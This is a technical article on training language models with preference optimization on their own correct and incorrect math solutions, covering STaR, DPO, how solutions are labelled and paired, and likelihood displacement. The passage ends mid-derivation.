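# Preference optimization on a model's own correct and incorrect reasoning chains

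## Background: learning from a model's own solutions

Preference optimization on a model's own reasoning chains trains language models to solve problems, mainly mathematical ones. The model attempts each training problem several times, and training then shifts it toward the correct attempts and away from the incorrect ones. Nobody has to write worked solutions or mark individual steps. The simplest form of the method requires only the correct final answer to each problem, and one variant does not require even that. Most of the founding work dates from 2024.

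A "solution" here is a complete response, correct or incorrect, consisting of a reasoning chain (the written steps) and a final answer. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives a typical example of each kind. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many. One model left out the doubling and wrote that John has 10 + 5 = 15 roommates. A larger model doubled the 10 before adding five and got the correct answer, 25.

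### Probability and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of these probabilities, one for each token, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

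Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The products get very small. A solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, or a log-probability of about −21. The absolute figure means little, so training methods compare the probabilities of two solutions to the same problem, or the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the same solution.

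A model generates a solution one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. One different token early on can change the rest of the chain, so the same problem yields different solutions. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much they differ. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives one fixed output per problem.

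### What counts as solving a problem

Greedy accuracy is the share of problems for which the single, fixed output of greedy decoding ends in the right answer. Majority voting samples several solutions for each problem and submits the most frequent final answer. Pass@k is more lenient, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct.

Suppose a model answers the roommate problem ten times, and five solutions end in the correct answer, 25, three in 15 and two in other numbers. Majority voting selects 25. If three solutions ended in 25 and five in 15, majority voting would select the wrong answer, but pass@10 would still count the problem as solved because at least one sample is correct. Pass@k measures whether the model can produce a correct solution within k samples. It can't be used to answer questions, because only someone who already has the answer can pick out the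 correct sample.

The gaps between these measures can be large. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-70B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, on grade-school word problems. Its greedy accuracy was 55.6%, while a vote over 32 samples reached 70.7% with no further training. The measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same data. Its accuracy with one guess kept rising slowly, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They suggest that the model grew overconfident and its samples stopped covering the range of possible solutions. A claim that a training method "improves reasoning" should therefore specify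 which measure improved.

### GSM8K and MATH

Two problem sets recur throughout this literature. Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, about 7,500 of them for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, rated by difficulty from 1 to 5. Every MATH solution puts its final answer in a marked box, so a program can grade answers by comparing strings.

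MATH and GSM8K were both hard for language models in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and estimated that reaching 40% by scale alone would take around $10^{35}$ parameters. That forecast proved far too pessimistic. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard based on 500 of the MATH problems, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% in January 2026, and the company has stopped running it on new models. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Leading models can now solve much harder problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs.

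The older scores remain useful for comparing training methods on the same model. Comparing across models is riskier, partly because of leakage, and some of what looks like arithmetic in recent small models is probably recall. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models for signs of having memorized GSM8K and found them on 21% to 78% of the samples, depending on the model. It found no such signs in any of the four on a version of the problems with redefined operators.

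### Training on the correct solutions only

The straightforward way to teach a model from solutions is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the log-probability of each solution in a training set, using the sum given above as the objective. Solutions are harder to obtain than final answers, so one idea was to let the model write its own solutions and keep only those that reach the known answer.

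In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a model on its own correct solutions. They showed the model a few worked examples, had it attempt every training problem once, and fine-tuned the original model on the solutions whose final answer was right. The fine-tuned model then generated the next batch of solutions. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.1%.

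The loop has a built-in limit, which the mathematics makes plain. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximate way to maximize the expected number of correct answers. The gradient of that objective, the direction in which training moves the model, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i \text{ correct}) \, \nabla \log \pi(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

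The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is one for a correct solution and zero for an incorrect one, so failed attempts add nothing to the sum and the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. On GSM8K, the final training set covered only a quarter of the problems. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for a chain leading to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This raised accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

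Rejection fine-tuning samples many solutions per problem, while STaR samples one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions per problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K for LLaMA-7B, another early Meta model, rose from 35.9% after ordinary SFT to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled solutions from several models. Most of the gain seems to have come from variety among the solutions. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions per problem than the 7-billion one (89 against 53) but fewer distinct ones (2.8 against 5.3), and its accuracy did not improve. Zelikman and colleagues had tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and found that they made the model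 worse, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' arithmetic check may account for part of the difference, though the models differed too.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that training on self-generated correct solutions worked as well as training on about twice as much data from larger models. But adding more of these solutions for a fixed set of problems could leave accuracy flat or even lower it. A solution can contain a wrong or irrelevant step and still end in the right number, and SFT raises the probability of that step along with all the others.

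### What to do with the errors

All of these methods throw the incorrect solutions away. For LLaMA-7B, that meant nearly half of everything that Yuan and colleagues sampled.

Cobbe and colleagues had already used incorrect solutions, along with correct ones, to train a verifier, a second model that scores new candidate solutions so that the best can be picked. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a verifier to the STaR loop. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem, trained the solver on the correct ones, and added all of them to a pool of training data for the verifier. They trained the verifier with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that widens the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a dispreferred text. When the verifier selected from 64 candidates, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 6 to 17 percentage points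 higher on mathematics than with earlier methods.

V-STaR uses the errors, but its solver still trains only on correct solutions. The errors therefore help only when a user samples many solutions and ranks them with a second model. The obvious next step is to apply the preference loss to the solver. Hosseini and colleagues tested something close to this by having their verifier, which is itself a language model, write solutions. Within 2,000 training updates, the verifier had become much better at ranking solutions but worse at producing them.

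Pang and colleagues made it work for the solver a few months later, with one addition to the loss. They start with a model that already solves some of the training problems and sample a few dozen solutions to each one. They sort the solutions into correct and incorrect by comparing the final answers with the known answers. They then form preference pairs, each with a correct solution as the chosen one and an incorrect solution to the same problem as the rejected one. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of the model as the point of comparison, and the added loss term directly rewards high probability for the chosen solution. If accuracy is still rising, they repeat the process with the new model.

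Four rounds of preference optimization raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%. The first round reached 73.1%, whereas SFT on the chosen solutions from that round reached 65.2%. Both runs trained on the same correct solutions, so the gap of about eight points is a fair first estimate of how much the incorrect solutions improved accuracy.

### With an answer key and without one

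In ordinary mathematical training, one of the method's two main settings, the labels come from an answer key or a checker, such as a program that runs code against tests. These labels are mostly reliable for the final answer but don't show whether the steps are correct.

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the strong model) has no answer key and must learn from a less capable one (the weak model) without simply copying its mistakes. Burns and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a stand-in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise systems that outperform them. Yang and colleagues applied it to reasoning. They split a training set in half, fine-tuned a weak model such as Llama2-7b on the first half with its worked solutions, and gave the strong model, Llama2-70b, only the questions from the second half. The strong model must then sort its own solutions by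 some other sign of correctness, such as agreement among samples. The researchers withhold the correct answers from training and use them afterwards to measure how accurate the sorting was.

The main alternative to these methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At every training step, RLVR samples new solutions from the current model, scores each one with a checker, and makes high-scoring solutions more probable. A common RLVR algorithm is GRPO, which compares each solution's score with the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues) lists GRPO among the prevalent methods for training reasoning models.

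## How correct and incorrect solutions are labelled and paired

The program that sorts a model's solutions into correct and incorrect usually looks only at the final answers. If $a$ is the known answer to problem $x$, and $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that the program extracts from solution $y$, the correctness label is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

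The reasoning chain doesn't enter into it.

A solution's label depends on its formatting as well as its mathematics, because the final answer has to be found before it can be checked. Pang and colleagues told their model to introduce its answer with a fixed phrase, and for MATH they also put four worked examples in the prompt to show the format. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues use a program that takes the last whole number in a marked box, or the last whole number in the solution if there is no box. A solution without an answer counts as incorrect, and one that reaches the right number but presents it badly can be labelled incorrect too.

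### Answer keys, checkers and agreement

The simplest way to check an answer against an answer key is exact matching, which compares the two as strings of characters. This is enough when every answer is a plain whole number, but it fails when the same answer can be written in several ways. If the key has 1/2, exact matching marks both 0.5 and 2/4 as incorrect.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, avoid this with Math-Verify, an open-source checker. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the checker first repairs small formatting faults and converts each answer into an algebraic expression. It then tests whether the two answers are the same text, or the same expression in a different order, such as a + b and b + a. If not, it tests whether they are equal as numbers to a set precision, so that 0.333333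 matches 1/3, or whether subtracting one from the other leaves zero, so that $(x+1)^2$ matches $x^2+2x+1$.

Such details can affect many results. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the math grading on a widely used public leaderboard as broken, and reports that the company re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted to it. Checkers still make some errors, which become wrong labels during training.

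A checker that runs code against tests misses any bug that no test triggers. Formal proof checkers are much stricter because they verify that each step of a proof, written in a language such as Lean, follows from the ones before it. The label therefore covers the reasoning, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Without an answer key or a checker, the most common final answer among the samples can be treated as correct. The labels then depend on that answer being right, though requiring a minimum vote share or weighting the votes can make them more reliable.

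### From samples to pairs

Suppose a bakery fills three trays with ten rolls each and then sells five rolls. How many are left? A model solves this problem eight times. Five solutions end in the correct answer, 25. Two end in 15, because the model subtracted five rolls from every tray, and one ends in 30, because the model didn't subtract the rolls that were sold.

The answer in the key is 25, so five solutions are correct and three are incorrect. Labelling by agreement would give the same labels here. Any correct solution can be the chosen one and any incorrect solution the rejected one, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs. If either set were empty, there would be no pairs and the problem would be left out.

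Researchers differ over which of the possible pairs to use. Pang and colleagues pair correct and incorrect solutions in order, return to the start of either set when it runs out, and stop after K pairs. With K = 10, each correct solution to the bakery problem would appear twice and each incorrect one three or four times. On GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions per problem and formed ten pairs from them, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering. Lanchantin and colleagues draw one correct and one incorrect solution at random each time a problem comes up in training.

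*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses each solution only once, so the bakery problem would give three pairs. It pairs each correct solution with the incorrect one that has the greatest edit distance from it, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

Random pairing also samples mistakes in proportion to how often the model makes them. Two of the three incorrect bakery solutions end with the answer 15, so a random draw picks that mistake as the rejected solution two times out of three. Training therefore focuses most on the model's most common errors, which is probably desirable.

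### Random pairs or best against worst

Many requests have no final answer to check. For these, researchers often score the responses with a second model, called a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues do this for general instructions but use random pairs for mathematics. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which a large language model scores the responses. For helpfulness data, this version keeps a pair only if the best response scores above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

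Best-against-worst pairing is riskier in mathematics, because a reward model can score a wrong solution above a correct one. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compares several reward models' scores for sampled solutions and reference solutions. At best, a reward model scored an incorrect solution above the reference in 3.11% of cases, and the least reliable model did so in more than 12%. If a reward model gave its top score to a neatly written bakery solution that ended in 15, that solution would become the chosen one unless its answer was checked against an answer key.

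Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, compared the pairing rules directly. They sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem, built pairs in four ways and ran one round of DPO on each set. One reward model scored whole solutions. Another scored each step, and they used the lowest step score as the solution's score. The fourth set added pairs that each matched a high-scoring correct solution with an incorrect one that the step-scoring model had ranked near the top. The table gives greedy accuracy in percent, averaged over four math test sets.

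| Model | Before training | Random pairs from the answer key | Best against worst, whole-solution scores | Best against worst, step scores | Step scores plus tempting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 |

The choice of base model matters far more than the pairing rule. Every rule produced a gain of at least 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but none produced more than 1.1 on Llama 3.1 8B. The differences between rules are mostly under a point, too small to rank them confidently. Random pairs do about as well as best-against-worst pairs and don't require a second model, so random pairing is a good choice wherever an answer key exists. The tempting errors may be worth adding, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the 7-billion-parameter model.

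### Which problems yield pairs

Let $p$ be the solve rate, the chance that one sampled solution is correct. If the samples are independent, all $N$ are correct with probability $p^N$ and all are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^N$. Neither case leaves anything to pair, so the chance that a problem yields at least one pair is

$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

Ellison and colleagues analyze the same formula for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of solutions that all receive the same score. Some values:

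| Solve rate | Chance of a pair, N = 8 | Chance of a pair, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 79% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 96% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

The chance that a problem yields a pair is highest at a solve rate of one half, so the training data tilts toward problems of medium difficulty. If 500 problems have a solve rate of 5% and another 500 have a solve rate of 50%, drawing eight samples for each problem yields pairs for about 168 of the hard problems and 496 of the medium ones. The hard problems' share of the set falls from half to about a quarter.

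The pairing rule can further reduce the share of pairs that come from hard problems. A hard problem that remains after filtering often has only one correct solution. If each solution can appear only once, that problem contributes one pair, while a problem with four correct and four incorrect solutions contributes four. Pang and colleagues' rule gives both problems the same number of pairs, but every pair from the hard problem uses the same correct solution.

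Much of the sampling also goes to waste. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their math problems in each batch. When Ellison and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, only 45.8% of its groups of eight solutions contained both correct and incorrect ones. They then used a short trial run to favor problems whose groups seemed likely to become mixed during training. This raised the share of mixed groups to 60.7% and average math accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%.

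Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *HS-STaR* that the tilt toward medium-difficulty problems is mostly not harmful. They estimated each problem's solve rate from 100 samples, then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on one band of difficulty at a time. Training only on problems with solve rates between 12.5% and 87.5% gave slightly better results (by 0.2 points) than training on all of them, while training only on the easier or only on the harder problems gave significantly worse results. Part of that gap could be because very easy and very hard problems yield fewer pairs, but the middle band still did best when Xiong and colleagues gave each band in turn the whole sampling budget.

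Their method, based on this finding, takes three samples per problem to roughly estimate difficulty, then uses the remaining samples on problems of medium difficulty. On Qwen2.5-7B, its average accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of the best alternative they tried with the same number of samples.

### Recovering the lost problems

More samples help at both ends of the scale, as the table shows, but they require more computation. Other remedies require less, but each works at only one end.

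For problems that the model always gets wrong, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution from GSM8K to the correct set. A problem then yields no pair only if all the samples are correct, so the chance of a pair rises to $1 - p^N$, where $p$ is the solve rate and $N$ is the number of samples. At a solve rate of 5%, a pair is practically certain. However, this method needs a human-written solution, and the model didn't write the chosen text in those pairs. Their multiple-choice science questions came without worked solutions, so they had to drop every question that the model never answered correctly.

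For problems that the model always gets right, the usual remedy is to raise the sampling temperature so that it makes more mistakes. Pang and colleagues sampled GSM8K solutions at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two, hoping to get enough incorrect ones. Tu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 over six rounds. They suspect that the added variety improved their final model, but they didn't test this separately.

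A higher temperature doesn't always produce enough errors. On the science questions, Pang and colleagues collected about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they raised the temperature to 1.3 for the third. A higher temperature can also let more solutions with bad reasoning into the correct set, as happened with STaR.

A third option is to create the errors deliberately. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. Some rejected outputs are made by shifting the correct grid or adding noise to it, and others by reversing part of the program that generates it. Every puzzle can then yield a pair, however often the model solves it, but the model might never have made these mistakes itself.

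### When the label and the reasoning disagree

Labelling solutions by their final answer can mark flawed reasoning as correct or sound reasoning as incorrect. For example, a solution to the bakery problem might count three trays of ten as 20 rolls and then add the five instead of subtracting them. The two errors cancel out to give the right answer, 25, so the solution is labelled "correct" and can be used as the chosen one in a pair.

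How often a faulty solution is labelled "correct" depends on how easy it is to reach the right answer by accident. Hwang and colleagues argue that a correct answer strongly indicates sound reasoning when the answer could be any number, but not when the question is true/false or multiple-choice. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are sound and 60% contain a real error. On a question with four options, faulty solutions that amount to guesses reach the right answer a quarter of the time. Faulty solutions with the right answer are then 15% of all solutions and 27% of those labelled "correct" (15 of every 55). If the answer is a number that faulty solutions reach only 1% of the time, they are about 1.5% of those labelled "correct".

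Pang and colleagues nevertheless raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 77.8% to 86.7% in three rounds on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the grid puzzles above. They conclude that the method seems robust to lucky guesses. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the test questions were also multiple-choice, and the model could have scored higher by getting better at picking options without reasoning any better.

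The opposite case is a solution that is right until its last line. A model might correctly multiply three trays by ten, set out to subtract the five rolls sold, and write 30 − 5 = 15. The whole solution is then labelled incorrect and used as a rejected one, including the correct multiplication. Hwang and colleagues show an example from GSM8K in which the model added 0.04 instead of subtracting it. They point out that the steps after such a slip can still be logically sound.

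Rejecting mostly correct text may limit how much training raises the probability of correct solutions. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO training barely raised the probability of some correct solutions and lowered that of others. The smallest changes tended to occur on problems where the incorrect solutions were partly correct. Pairing single steps instead of whole solutions is one way to avoid this.

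These hard cases explain why many training sets leave out proofs and multiple-choice questions. Lanchantin and colleagues removed both from NuminaMath, a large collection of math problems. They objected to multiple-choice questions because a model can earn a "correct" label by picking any option, without producing any useful reasoning. They also removed machine-generated problems, whose listed answers may be wrong, which left 261,440 problems.

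Comparing final answers can't separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational, for example, ends with the statement that √2 is irrational. A formal proof checker could tell them apart, but only if the model can write its proofs in a formal language.

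## How the DPO loss acts on a pair of solutions

Training on a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem requires a loss, a number that falls as the model comes to favor the correct one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the DPO loss for human judgments of summaries and chat replies. In reasoning, correctness labels replace those judgments and the mathematics stays the same.

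### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from an older goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward for solution $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over solutions sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

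This goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible solutions sum to one. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the best model with β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct solution against an incorrect one by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A small β therefore allows large departures from the reference model.

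Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because there are far too many possible solutions to sum over. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and rearranged the equation to give the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any model therefore implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant that is the same for every solution to the problem. Preferences enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns a gap between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers the first item. Let $y_w$ be the chosen solution (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). If their rewards are $r_w$ and $r_l$, the probability is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The subtraction cancels the unknown $Z(x)$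 and leaves the margin:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Each pair requires only four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the frozen reference.

The Bradley–Terry model is an awkward fit for preferences derived from an answer key. Human judges disagree, so a finite reward gap can describe their preferences, but with an answer key the correct solution always wins. That corresponds to a probability of 1, which $\sigma(m)$ approaches only as the margin $m$ goes to infinity. The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the margin grows, so in practice someone has to decide when to stop training.

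### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows what one training step does to a pair:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \big(1 - \sigma(m)\big) \, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed terms push the chosen solution's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight. The factor in front, $\beta(1 - \sigma(m))$, is the weight on the whole pair.

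At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5β. This holds even when the incorrect solution is far more probable than the correct one, because the margin measures change from the reference, not the current ranking. The weight drops to 0.12β at a margin of 2 and below 0.01β at a margin of 5. If the margin instead falls to −2, the weight rises to 0.88β. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose margins are still small or negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the loss without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

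### Only the difference counts

The DPO loss depends on how the chosen solution's log-probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when the chosen solution becomes less likely. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen solution starts at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one at −42. The margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the chosen solution is at −44 and the rejected one at −66. Their log-probabilities have fallen by 4 and 24, so the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 24) = 2 and the loss has dropped to 0.127. But the correct solution is now about 55 times less likely than before, since $e^4 \approx 55$.

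Two other outcomes have exactly the same loss:

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Margin | Loss | Effect on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to −36 | −42 to −58 | 2 | 0.127 | 55 times more likely |
| −40 to −40 | −42 to −62 | 2 | 0.127 | no change |
| −40 to −44 | −42 to −66 | 2 | 0.127 | 55 times less likely |

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model minimizes the DPO loss, multiplying its probabilities for all the training solutions to a problem by the same small factor gives another model that minimizes the loss. The freed probability can go to any outputs outside the training data.

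Training can widen the margin by raising the chosen solution's log-probability, but only up to zero. A chosen solution at −40 can therefore gain at most 40, which adds at most 4 to the margin when β is 0.1. Training can also widen the margin by lowering the rejected solution's log-probability, which has no lower limit. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, pushing the rejected solution's probability toward zero can optimize the loss whatever happens to the chosen one.

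The DPO loss gives little protection against leaving the reference model, even though it is derived from a penalty for doing so, because the original penalty covers every possible output and the loss evaluates only the two in the pair. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same loss also follows from a weaker goal, in which the penalty covers only the solutions in the training data. Each solution's share of the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, when the solution has about 37% of its reference probability. If the penalty covers all outputs, lowering the probability of some raises the probability of others, and the total penalty can't go below zero. Under the weaker goal, increases outside the training data add nothing to the penalty,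 so the best model gives every training solution, including the correct one, at most 37% of its original probability.

The result requires that some output outside the training data have at least as high a reward. In mathematics, the same correct solution in different words would meet this condition. The proof shows that the DPO loss allows the chosen solution's probability to fall, but not that training must make it fall.

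There is one real constraint when the solutions come from the reference model itself, as they do here. Averaged over fresh samples, correct and incorrect together, the change in log-probability can't be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

If half the samples are correct, an average gain of 4 on those requires an average fall of at least 4 on the incorrect ones. The incorrect solution in the first row of the table falls by 16, which would allow correct solutions to rise substantially, so something other than this constraint must be responsible when they fall.

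### Displacement with a single token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but leaves the chosen responses with a lower average log-probability than at the start.

Earlier work attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to long responses, large training sets or the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment without the first two. They gave a model a single statement and had it reply with one token to show whether it agreed. After brief SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on that one prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

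| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | After the largest drop | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | variants of No, and Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of No, and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of Yes |
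| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of Sure, and Maybe, No, Never |

Many of the shifts in probability are harmless, such as from "Yes" to "yes", but others favor the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to reply "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw similar results in models that had skipped SFT, so SFT can't be the cause.

Their explanation is geometric. Before predicting a token, a language model computes an internal vector, the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. Training on one pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction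 may have little to do with the chosen token.

A made-up example shows how "Yes" can end up with the highest score. Suppose each word is a vector whose first coordinate represents negative meaning and whose second represents mildness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), because "No" is less negative and milder. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but it raises the score of "Yes" the most. After enough steps, "Yes" scores higher than "No".

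Displacement isn't inevitable with a single token. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove that the chosen token's probability rises in a simplified model. They also saw it rise when they trained GPT-2 small to label short texts, preferring "Positive" to "Negative" or the reverse. Their proof holds the hidden embedding fixed and lets only the token vectors move. A training step then changes only the scores of the two tokens in the pair, so no third token can become more likely relative to the chosen one. Razin and colleagues let both the embedding and the token vectors move, as happens when a whole model is trained. Their account is also compatible with the GPT-2 result, since the outcome depends on how the particular vectors are arranged.

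### Gradients that move both solutions together

Real solutions have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and there the main cause of displacement seems to be interference between the two halves of the gradient. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C \left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

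$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C \left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the step size times the pair's weight. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a change that makes one solution more likely also makes the other more likely. The margin can't shrink in such a step, but the inner product and the two gradient lengths decide how it grows:

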